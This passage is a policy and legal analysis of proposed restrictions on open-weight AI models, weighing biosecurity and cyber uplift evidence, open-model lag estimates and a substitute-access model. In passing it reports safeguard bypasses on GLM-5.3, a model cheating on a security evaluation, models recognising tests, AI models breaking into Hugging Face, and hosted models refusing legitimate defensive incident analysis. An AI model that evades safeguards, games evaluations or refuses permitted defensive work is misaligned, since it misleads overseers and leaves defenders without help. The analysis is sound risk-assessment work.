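Google and OpenAI signed within days, but Anthropic did not. On July 27 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why in a statement Anthropic published. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

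Amodei's main worry was that an authoritarian government might build stronger AI than the United States and use it for permanent military superiority or severe repression. He argued that this danger does not depend on whether anyone publishes the weights, and that the most dangerous model might be one that a company trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. He also worried about cyberattacks, biological attacks and models with serious alignment problems, and thought open weights could be riskier than closed ones in these areas. But he argued that a use ban would not address these dangers, because "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He preferred controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation and mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

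He also rejected the signatories' claim that broad access necessarily favours defenders. He feared that a capable model might help someone weaponise a virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years to deliver. He wanted rigorous testing before release to settle such questions.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reported that David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to defend its business model. This is a charge of regulatory capture, in which companies get a regulator to write rules that protect them from rivals. Masnick argued that Anthropic's alternatives would remove most of the value of open models.

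The charge of protectionism has some merit, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Amodei acknowledged that a use ban would shield American AI companies from competition. However, he opposed that ban, which would be odd if protection were the goal. The charge is more plausible against mandatory testing, which a large laboratory can afford more easily than a small one. Amodei's statement welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. Such an exemption would help small developers but not a competitor with highly capable open models.

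The other side had interests as well. Tom's Hardware noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Forlini pointed out that Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and that companies like Replit, which build products on other firms' models, gain from cheaper ones. She suggested that OpenAI, which had recently been required to work closely with the government before releasing a model, may have feared more official control over releases. So a reviewer can't tell from the companies' motives who is right. In any case, the reviewer has to judge the government's aim, which can be legitimate even if a company that lobbied for the rule expects to profit. The lobbying is a reason to check that company's evidence more carefully.

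### How to detect a pretext

A pretext is a stated aim that hides the real one. Officials seldom admit to using a pretext, so a reviewer has to infer it from what they wrote and did.

The best evidence of a restriction's real aim is usually the government's own record. In 2019 the US Supreme Court considered the Commerce Department's plan to ask about citizenship in the census. The department said the Justice Department needed the data to enforce voting rights, but the record showed that the commerce secretary had wanted the question from the start and gone looking for an agency to request it. The court called the explanation contrived and sent the decision back.

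Another warning sign is that the government has changed its stated reason for a restriction. In 1985, Canada's Supreme Court rejected the government's defense of an old Sunday closing law as a way to give workers a common day of rest, because Parliament had passed the law to enforce the Christian sabbath. Reviewers can also check whether the people and products a measure covers are the ones that pose the stated danger.

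The proposed use ban looks suspicious on several of these counts. Officials and their allies variously cited cyber risk, America's lead in AI and the theft of American research. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted Chinese models to meet the same standards as American ones, but, as Axios noted, the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own. If the aim is to prevent misuse, a ban based on nationality is also a poor fit, because it would cover a small Chinese model that sorts invoices but not an American open-weight model that is good at hacking.

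Reports of a renewed push for a ban came a few days before the British and American governments' testers, UK AISI and CAISI, published *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Their results put the model well below the best American ones. Perhaps a cheap rival alarmed officials more than any security finding did, though they may have seen early results in private.

Commentators' suspicions deserve less weight. Masnick compared the security case against Chinese models to the one against TikTok, which he considers a mixture of vague threats and hostility to China. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball's prediction that the administration would conclude its best strategy was to create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. An official's memo saying this would be strong evidence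 of a pretext, but an outside commentator's prediction is only a guess about what officials will do.

Governments often have several motives at once, and an improper one doesn't always invalidate a measure. In the TikTok case, the Supreme Court concluded that Congress would have passed the law for data security alone. The European Court of Human Rights asks which purpose was predominant. A use ban could survive under either approach if the government showed a security reason strong enough to explain the ban by itself.

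### Whether models help novices with biology

The aim must also concern a real danger. Courts don't require much proof at this step, but the evidence helps in wording the aim. For biological misuse, the most direct evidence comes from uplift trials, in which researchers compare people with access to an AI model to people with only the internet.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest such trial in a real laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models with their safety filters off. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on harmless tasks that stand in for the steps of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) finished the core sequence, compared with five of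 the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks and got further through the intermediate steps. Across all tasks, they estimated that AI raised success by a factor of about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

This is good evidence against a very large effect from those models, but not against a moderate one. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish. So few did that the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Unlike a real attacker, participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory.

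A co-author of the trial, writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, said that the result had surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk. The co-author cautioned that the trial addressed only one kind of threat, a novice doing laboratory work, and may have understated what people could do once they learned to use the models well. The co-author proposed running such trials about twice a year and tightening safeguards if they reveal a danger, but acknowledged that this works only if developers can reverse a release, which they can't do with published weights.

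Models help novices much more when the work stays on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 novices on difficult biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 per cent to 17 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio, so the gain in accuracy was somewhat smaller. Novices with AI beat experts without it on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, and nearly 90 per cent of them reported no difficulty getting past the models' safeguards. However, the researchers didn't assign everyone at random, and answering questions about virology is very different from growing a virus.

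Planning an attack falls somewhere between the two. In an Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks on paper, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used the model. The researchers counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written from scratch and in revised ones. Only the radiological plans met that standard, and biology showed the least improvement of the four fields. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the grades are experts' guesses about what would work.

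Amazon then trained the model against the problem and updated its content filter, and the model passed a retest. If Amazon had been releasing the weights, they would have included the extra training but not the filter, and users could have undone that training by fine-tuning.

These studies compare a model with the internet. For a decision about one more open release, a better comparison is with the open models people already have. A release's marginal risk is the danger it adds to what people could already do with other models and tools. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an attempt to measure this risk. The American company ran a small trial to test whether its new model, Beam, helped novices plan the reconstruction of a virus more than Kimi K3 did. The trial made the right comparison, but its result was not statistically significant and it involved no laboratory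 work.

Newer models may also have made the trials out of date. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, found in April 2026 that a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 beat every human expert's score on its written tests. Hong's trial shows that such scores don't translate directly into laboratory success, but that result dates from mid-2025 and may no longer hold. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) goes further and argues that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier, meaning the hands-on skill that people can't easily learn from text. It cites a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb.

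*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that people with basic university training in biology could gain more from AI than novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. The aim of delaying novices is easy to test, but it could leave out the more dangerous group.

### Cyberattacks

The evidence for cyber risk has changed faster. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, which UK AISI commissioned, tested 157 people on hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. Half of the participants used AI tools. Their advantage was not statistically significant, and participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with AI.

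By June 2026 RAND researchers had reached a much more worrying conclusion. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with humans and found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive hacking far more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without special expertise. An agent carries out the steps itself, so it matters much less whether the user knows how to ask for help or follow advice. In biology, most attackers do not yet have an equivalent and would still have to do the laboratory work by hand.

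Open models have some ability to carry out cyberattacks. In their assessment of Kimi K3, UK AISI and CAISI tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test of 41 browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best models did on about 20. But Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of these attacks. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the testers concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems if someone directed it and gave it a way in.

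Small, weakly defended systems are common, so Semafor went too far in taking the model's weak performance as a sign that it posed no threat to national security. UK AISI had also found that earlier open models were only four to seven months behind the leading closed models in cyber ability, according to Import AI (2026).

### The three measures

The use ban can pass this step, depending on its aim. Preventing biological or cyber misuse is legitimate, though given Amodei's objection, it is unclear why a government with that aim would restrict ordinary companies. The next step tests whether the ban would reduce misuse. A more convincing aim would be to protect American companies, which might build a model with hidden flaws into their products or come to depend on a supplier that Beijing controls. If the record showed that officials mainly wanted to protect American developers' sales, the ban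 would fail this step in Germany, and probably in most places that use the four-step test.

**The publication ban** has a clearer aim. It applies to both domestic and foreign developers, and only to models above a set level of danger, so there is less reason to suspect protectionism. The law should still specify which danger the ban is meant to prevent. The case for a limit on hacking ability is now based on direct tests of what models can do, while the case for a biological limit depends more on written tests and on how bad an attack could be. If the government is mainly worried about a foreign army, it would need evidence about what that army lacks, and trials with novices are largely irrelevant.

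The testing duty meets the legitimate-aim requirement most easily, because its immediate aim is to find out whether a model is dangerous while the developer can still hold it back. To justify that duty, the government doesn't have to assume that open models are more dangerous than closed ones. The power to refuse release needs closer scrutiny. If officials could refuse a model on grounds of "national security" alone, they could use the tests to protect a favoured company, and a court would struggle to establish that they had done so. Courts expect clear standards when officials license speech, and such standards would help here too if they listed the dangers that justify a refusal.

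## Suitability: whether the restriction reduces the danger

A restriction passes the second step if it advances its aim to some degree. Few measures fail, but in 1980 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court struck down a requirement that falconers pass a shooting test to get a licence. Falconers don't hunt with guns, so the test did nothing for falconry. The EU's Court of Justice also expects governments to pursue their aims consistently. German authorities had defended a state monopoly on sports betting as a curb on addiction while letting more addictive games, such as slot machines, expand. In 2010 the Court of Justice told German courts that they could reject the monopoly for that reason.

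For open weights, suitability depends on what changes for each group of users if nobody publishes them. The effect may be very different for a foreign intelligence agency, a criminal gang, a teenager with a laptop and a hospital's two-person IT team. Testing the model's abilities isn't enough to determine this effect. A model may be extremely good at hacking, but withholding it may still achieve nothing because everyone who wants that ability already has it.

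### Marginal risk and how OpenAI measured it

This way of thinking predates the current dispute. In 2020, Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe asked when publishing AI research helps attackers more than defenders. Two of the factors they listed were whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether defenders could absorb it and deploy a fix. In 2024, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that we should measure an open model's danger by its marginal risk. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) builds on both works.

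OpenAI tried to measure marginal risk before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. Eric Wallace, Olivia Watkins and colleagues at the company fine-tuned the model to be as dangerous as they could, as a well-equipped attacker might. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on capture-the-flag hacking challenges, in which the solver breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. They then compared the altered model with closed models and with open models already available for download.

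The altered model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its high-risk threshold in both fields. Compared with other open models, it may have slightly increased the biological capabilities available, but it did not advance the frontier much. Zhang reports that on one biology test of hands-on knowledge and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. Zhang accurately says that the release could add new biological capabilities, but leaves out how small the researchers thought the addition was.

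The study rightly tested the model that an attacker could make from the weights, rather than the safety-trained version that OpenAI was about to publish, and compared that model with real alternatives. But OpenAI was assessing a release that it wanted to make, the tests did not include laboratory work or attacks on defended networks, and the results cover only the models of August 2025.

The low figure also partly reflects what other developers had already published. This is a general weakness of marginal risk as a measure. Suppose ten developers each release a model slightly more dangerous than the last. Each can truthfully say that its own model added very little, but by the tenth release the danger has grown a great deal. Zhang adds that people can't compare results unless they agree on a baseline, which is often hard to do.

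A legislator can avoid part of this problem by assessing the whole rule instead of a single release. A ban that binds every developer in a country removes all of their models from the baseline, though not those of developers elsewhere, so it can reduce risk by much more than the marginal risk of any one model.

### Whom withholding delays

A single figure for marginal risk doesn't show how users differ. Commey's model treats groups of users separately and accounts for time. It assumes that a laboratory already has an AI model useful for both attack and defence, and must decide whether to publish the weights. If the laboratory withholds them, sophisticated adversaries, such as a state agency or an organised criminal group, will look for a substitute. The defenders, who are scattered software maintainers and organisations, many of them short of money, will also look for one. Opportunistic attackers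 mostly won't, but there are more of them when access is easy.

Each adversary or defender finds an adequate substitute after a random time. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on the task. Another model may be as good at finding software flaws but unable to carry out a whole intrusion. A group finds substitutes at a rate λ (lambda) per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. To keep the mathematics simple, Commey assumes that the chance of success in the next month doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted. Routes to a substitute include theft, independent development, distillation, buying access through an intermediary and waiting for a foreign release. If the routes are independent, their rates add.

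The next step is to work out how much access each group gets while the restriction lasts. Access now is worth more than access later, so the model discounts the future at a rate ρ (rho). A group that has the model from the first day and keeps it for ever gets 1/ρ discounted years of access. A group that waits T years gets e^(−ρT)/ρ. Averaging over all the possible waits gives the discounted access A:

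A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

A group's access, A, rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes. If adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, the restriction gives them a lead they would not have had if the weights had been published immediately.

Commey illustrates this with ρ = 0.35, an adversary rate of 0.95 and a defender rate of 0.70. Publishing at once would give each group 1/0.35 = 2.86 discounted years of access. Under the restriction, adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30) = 2.09 and defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05) = 1.90. The adversaries' lead is 0.18 discounted years, roughly two months of access at today's value.

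By the same figures, the restriction takes 0.77 discounted years from adversaries and 0.95 from defenders. If the stated aim is to delay sophisticated adversaries, the restriction passes the suitability step because adversaries lose some time, and the defenders' larger loss is weighed later. If the aim is to reduce the number of successful attacks, the defenders' loss already counts at this step, and the restriction could fail.

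Other rates reverse the result. In one of Commey's counterexamples, the adversary rate is 0.2 and the defender rate is 1.5. For this case, the paper instead measures how much publication adds to each group's expected capability one year later. If the model is equally useful to both groups, this increase is the chance that a group would still have no substitute after a year, or e^(−λ). The table applies both measures to both cases.

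| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| **Illustrative baseline** | | |
| Rate per year | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Discounted access lost | 0.77 years | 0.95 years |
| Chance of no substitute after a year | 39% | 50% |
| **Reverse case** | | |
| Rate per year | 0.2 | 1.5 |
| Average wait for a substitute | 5 years | 8 months |
| Discounted access lost | 1.82 years | 0.54 years |
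| Chance of no substitute after a year | 82% | 22% |

In the reverse case, publishing the weights would add about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'. Withholding them looks far better here, even though the AI model is the same.

The effect of publication depends on how useful the model is to each side, as well as on how fast each side finds substitutes. In another of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but publication can still help adversaries more because the model is five times as useful to them. The case for a restriction is clearest for opportunistic attackers. They have almost no other route to the capability, so withholding the weights keeps nearly all of it from them.

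All of these rates are assumptions, which Commey labels as illustrative, saying that the real ones can't be determined from the available evidence. Governments and their opponents therefore can't cite the model to show that a restriction works or backfires, but they can use it to see which facts the argument depends on. Commey also uses the model to rank release policies by overall welfare, which is a matter for balancing.

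The model assumes that adversaries and defenders search for substitutes independently, which fits open AI models badly. When a Chinese developer publishes a strong model, both groups can download it on the same day. If foreign releases are the main source of substitutes, the two groups' waiting times will be much closer than the baseline suggests, and most of the remaining difference will come from theft, private access and how quickly each group can put the files to use.

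### How far open models trail closed ones

Nobody has measured how long criminals or small defenders take to find a substitute, but several organisations have measured how long open models take to match closed ones. If a developer withholds the weights of a leading model while others keep publishing theirs, this lag is a rough guide to how long the restriction can delay someone who can run the next open model.

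The most useful estimate for cyber risk comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). In July 2026, its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open models lag closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months in AISI's internal tests of models released from January to September 2025. AISI matched each open model with a closed model that performed about as well and counted the months between their release dates.

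The evaluation used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws and cryptography, graded from beginner to expert, with five attempts at each. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind. The second was a set of attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step corporate attack that British and American testers later used to test Kimi K3. In that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

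DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated network than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not a leading one. The headline range therefore reflects GLM-5.2, the best open model of the time. GLM-5.2 is the right model for judging what attackers can get, but its results are weak evidence about open models in general.

AISI also treats the simulated networks as weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were few of them. It acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get the best out of them. It warns against extending the result beyond hacking, or assuming that open models will match the large jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Commey points out that AISI has not published the model-by-model results for 2025, so outsiders can't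 check how much the gap has narrowed.

Other estimates vary, partly because they measure different things. CAISI, the institute's American counterpart, looks at software, science and mathematics as well as hacking. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier overall, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in hacking than in general ability. *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, in Tom's Hardware, reported a shorter estimate by Mozilla.

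The measured lag also depends on the date of the comparison. Barry's estimate for the research group Epoch AI, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, looks longer than AISI's. But Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, counted back from October, whereas the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, had come out in August. Its score fell between those of closed models from March and April, so it was only four or five months behind at release. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores come from only a few tests. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind by December 3.

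In the newest cyber result, from December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro matched an Anthropic model from June on three new and better-defended simulated networks, and that the gap has stayed roughly the same.

| Measured by | Open model | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro | General | About 8 months |
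| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months by October |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days at release |
| AISI, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | About 5 months |

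If a source names the closed model that an open model matched but doesn't give the lag, the table uses the time between the two models' releases.

Benchmarks can make open models look closer to closed ones than they are. Zhipu placed GLM-5.2's coding between two Anthropic models newer than Opus 4.6, but CAISI found it significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on a software test CAISI had written itself, which no developer could have trained on. Models can also cheat on tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a security evaluation of that model by the testing firm Irregular. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) objects to tracking the gap between open and closed models with one fixed set of tests, because every benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. For example, nearly every recent model scored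 above 95 per cent on the mathematics tests CAISI used, so those tests could hardly show a gap.

On the cyber figures, four to seven months seems a fair estimate of the best open model's lag at release, much shorter than the year or more that Commey's baseline assumes. However, some users may wait longer for a usable substitute because they also need the hardware to run it. According to Commey, Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked AI chips for running Kimi K3. A state agency can arrange that quickly, but a small hospital probably can't, and most teenagers certainly can't unless someone else hosts the model.

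### A model that its developer held back

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it gave access only to selected defenders because the model could build complete cyberattacks by itself. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written for Anthropic, reported that an open model, GLM-5.3, had arrived with similarly strong abilities, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time.

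Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in how its Mythos Preview compares with Zhipu's GLM-5.3. On Epoch AI's cyber index, the open GLM-5.3 scored slightly lower, at 160 against 165. Still, holding Mythos Preview back seems to have kept roughly that level of ability from the public for four or five months. A delay of that length is enough for suitability, though its value depends on what the selected defenders did with the time.

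The end of the delay mattered most for people with small budgets. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) found in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that GLM-5.3 could work backwards from security fixes for a popular browser and attack recent versions of it before the fixes had reached users. The computing cost about $1,000. Intelligence agencies could presumably do this already, but many other people couldn't. This supports Commey's view that opportunistic attackers gain most from publication, although the experiment doesn't measure how many would try such an attack.

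### Where a rule still works after publication

A restriction also works only if someone obeys it, and once weights are public, no rule can reliably control copies on private machines. When CAISI tested GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers without sending any requests to the developer, Zhipu. A criminal can do the same, even if a government later orders Hugging Face to take the model down. That order would inconvenience casual users, but anyone who already had the files could pass them on.

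Companies that host models for others are much easier to reach because they have offices, bank accounts and customer records, and many users depend on them for the strongest open models. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often the best placed to act against misuse. Lawfare describes a push by American politicians to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, with the Treasury secretary saying that sanctions are "on the table". Requiring hosts to screen for attacks would mainly hinder opportunists who can't afford their own machines. It would do less to stop a gang that rents bare servers and loads the model itself, or that uses a host abroad. It would also become less effective if smaller models became as capable as today's largest.

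Ordinary business use falls somewhere in between. A company that builds a Chinese model into a product has contracts, auditors and former employees who may disclose it. Internal use is hard to see from outside, and Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 reflects this. According to TechInformed, larger hosting businesses must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot, but companies that use the model only internally need not. A government can inspect companies in ways that Moonshot can't, but it would first have to know which ones to inspect. In November, the House committees' report still recommended that officials find out which models were running.

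Export controls work best on things that someone still holds. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its models Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Khawam recounts that Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all customers worldwide. The order was blunt, but it took effect because Anthropic still held the models, whereas the same order could not have disabled weights that had already been published.

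Controls that apply before publication could restrict access to weights, but they have limits. Just Security argues that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their customers are, which would end open access, and would do little about misuse at home. Ending open access is a drawback, but it also means that the controls would have an effect. They would be less suitable if the feared attackers are domestic. Controls on chips can slow the training of future models, but Commey notes that they can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing weights it has already trained. Neither kind of control would fully prevent distillation. The Decoder reports that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which are closed.

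### Would the three measures reduce the danger?

Amodei's objection to the use ban is largely right. The ban would do very little to prevent misuse, because the weights would stay online for anyone willing to ignore the law. It would probably stop American companies from hosting the models, so an attacker without hardware would lose some convenient services and have to use foreign ones. A lenient court might accept that this advances the aim to some degree. A court that expected consistency would be less likely to accept a ban based on nationality.

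A use ban could even make defence worse. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's security team tried to analyse the attack with hosted commercial models. The hosted models refused because the records contained real attack code. The team finished the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, as Commey recounts. A use ban would have forbidden that. This is one incident, and no one knows how often hosted models refuse such requests or how long it takes to get an exception.

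If the aim is to keep hidden flaws out of American products, the use ban fits much better, because it binds the companies that would otherwise build the models into those products. The evidence of danger is mixed. CAISI found that no publicly known attack could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, but that tailored attacks succeeded sooner than they did against American closed models. Companies that switched to the American models would therefore gain some protection. The ban also suits the aim of avoiding dependence on China, though less obviously than it did for Huawei's equipment, because no one in Beijing can switch off weights that an American company already has.

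The effect of a publication ban depends on which countries adopt it. In early December 2026 the leading American open model was Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka puts about three months behind China's Kimi K3.1 Pro in general ability. An American ban that stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo would have withheld very little from anyone able to run Kimi. A Chinese ban on Kimi K3.1 Pro would have left Ergo as the best open model, delaying public access to Kimi's level of ability by about three months. If both countries had banned publication, people would have had to wait for a developer elsewhere to publish a comparable model, or steal the weights.

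Suppose, purely for illustration, that foreign releases contribute 0.6 to the adversaries' rate of 0.95. By Commey's formula, ending those releases would cut the rate to 0.35 and raise the average wait from about one year to nearly three.

Even a ban in one country passes the suitability step if it applies to a model clearly ahead of anything public, because it delays opportunists at least until the next foreign release. The ban fails if its limit is so low that equally dangerous weights are already available. A limit can become too low quickly. On the simulated corporate network, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 got six steps further on average than GLM-5.2, which had come out only a month earlier. A law with a fixed limit could be out of date before it took effect, so legislators would need to let someone adjust the limit. In biology, a limit may already be too late, because open models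 came close to closed ones on OpenAI's written test in 2025.

A testing duty reduces danger only if somebody acts on the results, by fixing the model or refusing its release. Both are possible before publication, so the duty passes the suitability test fairly easily, provided that the testers examine what an attacker could do with the weights. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, but CAISI did not do it with GLM-5.2, which it tested with the built-in safeguards in place.

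The release of Kimi K3 suggests that there can be time for a quick check before weights are published. Moonshot offered hosted access on July 16, British and American testers published preliminary results on July 23, and Moonshot published the weights on July 27. But the testers ran only a limited set of tests and had no power to stop the release. A national testing duty, like a national publication ban, would not stop a foreign developer from publishing without permission, but it could still keep an untested model off domestic hosting services.

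Tests are also better at finding danger than at ruling it out. Zhang cites the AI researcher David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can't show that a system is safe. In the same month, Anthropic said it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. A testing duty will therefore stop some dangerous models and let others through. It still meets the suitability requirement, because a measure does not have to work every time to be suitable.

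### The missing evidence

Commey proposes that anyone reviewing a release should name the affected groups, list each one's routes to a substitute and estimate what publication would add over a stated period. At present a reviewer would have to leave much of that form blank. The main gaps for this step are:

- how long state agencies and criminal groups take to get an adequate substitute, by each route
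- how long small defenders take, and what it costs them to put the model to use
- how many attackers act only because weights are free to download, and how much harm they do
- how far open models trail closed ones in biology, where CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 measured how readily and in how much detail it answered sensitive questions, not whether the answers were right
- which models attackers used in real incidents, and whether they downloaded the weights or went through a host
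- whether foreign developers would keep publishing if one large country stopped

Governments could collect some of the missing evidence fairly cheaply. Police and security agencies could record which models they find in their investigations, and hosts could report how often they block an attack and how often a blocked customer moves to another service. The last gap is harder to fill because it depends on decisions that the Chinese government had not made by the autumn of 2026.

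## Necessity: whether a milder measure would do as well

A restriction that does some good can still fail the third step, necessity. Here a reviewer compares the restriction with an alternative. The restriction fails only if the alternative would serve the aim equally well and limit the right less.

A publication ban is hard to beat on effectiveness because, when it works, it keeps a dangerous model's weights from everyone, while most milder measures let some people have them. Less restrictive measures are easy to find, so whether a ban is necessary depends largely on how close an alternative must come to the ban's effectiveness.

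### When the alternative is almost as good

Suppose a publication ban would prevent 50 serious cyberattacks a year and a milder rule would prevent 48. German courts follow the strict reading of necessity, which few measures fail. On that reading, the ban passes because the milder rule would prevent fewer attacks. The two additional attacks the ban would prevent then count in its favour at the balancing step.

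Canada's Supreme Court reads the requirement more loosely. In 2009 it considered an Alberta rule that every driving licence must carry a photograph. Members of a Hutterite colony, who believe that the Bible forbids photographs, proposed licences that had no photo and could not be used as identification. The court said that an alternative is enough if it achieves the aim in a "real and substantial manner", even if not to exactly the same degree. It still rejected the proposal, because each missing photo weakened the database that the province used to catch identity thieves. A Canadian court might strike down the ban in the example above, while a German court would go on to balancing.

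Nobody has figures as exact as 48 and 50 for AI models. Real estimates would have wide, overlapping ranges, so a reviewer often couldn't tell which measure works better. The answer also depends on how much safety the government decides it wants. Several milder measures might be enough to delay novices by a year, but none can match a ban if the aim is the lowest possible risk.

An alternative may be milder for one group and harsher for another. German courts don't accept an alternative that puts a heavier burden on third parties or the public. This rule matters for several alternatives to a publication ban that spare AI developers by giving work to others, such as the volunteers who maintain free software.

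### Testing before release

A publication ban that applies only above a set level of dangerous capability already requires someone to measure that capability, so it is close to a testing duty, the apparent milder alternative. The ban lets the developer judge its own model and risk a penalty if it is wrong, whereas the duty requires a tester to check the model before release. If both use the same limit, the duty should protect the public at least as well as the ban.

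Whether a duty to get permission before release is milder than a ban depends on the developer. A developer that is refused permission is slightly better off than under the ban, since it learns what to fix and can try again. A developer with a harmless model is worse off, because it has to wait for permission the ban would not have required. A legislator could solve most of this problem by exempting models that a quick, cheap check shows to be well below the limit.

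Zhipu and the safety organisation Concordia AI say in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) that the limit should be lower for open models than for hosted ones, because nobody monitors how open models are used. They also want testers to measure the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of the model after altering it.

OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss are still the best public example of this approach, but Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged the results by its own framework, without outside oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable evaluations. Voluntary testing is milder than a duty to test, but it doesn't cover developers who choose not to do it.

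Even universal testing has limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that capabilities develop unpredictably and that it is hard to estimate how a release will change risk once people start using it. Tse and colleagues add that leading models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can give defenders early access to the weights and publish them later, instead of withholding them permanently. Similarly, researchers who find a security flaw in software usually keep the details private for about 90 days so that the company can fix it.

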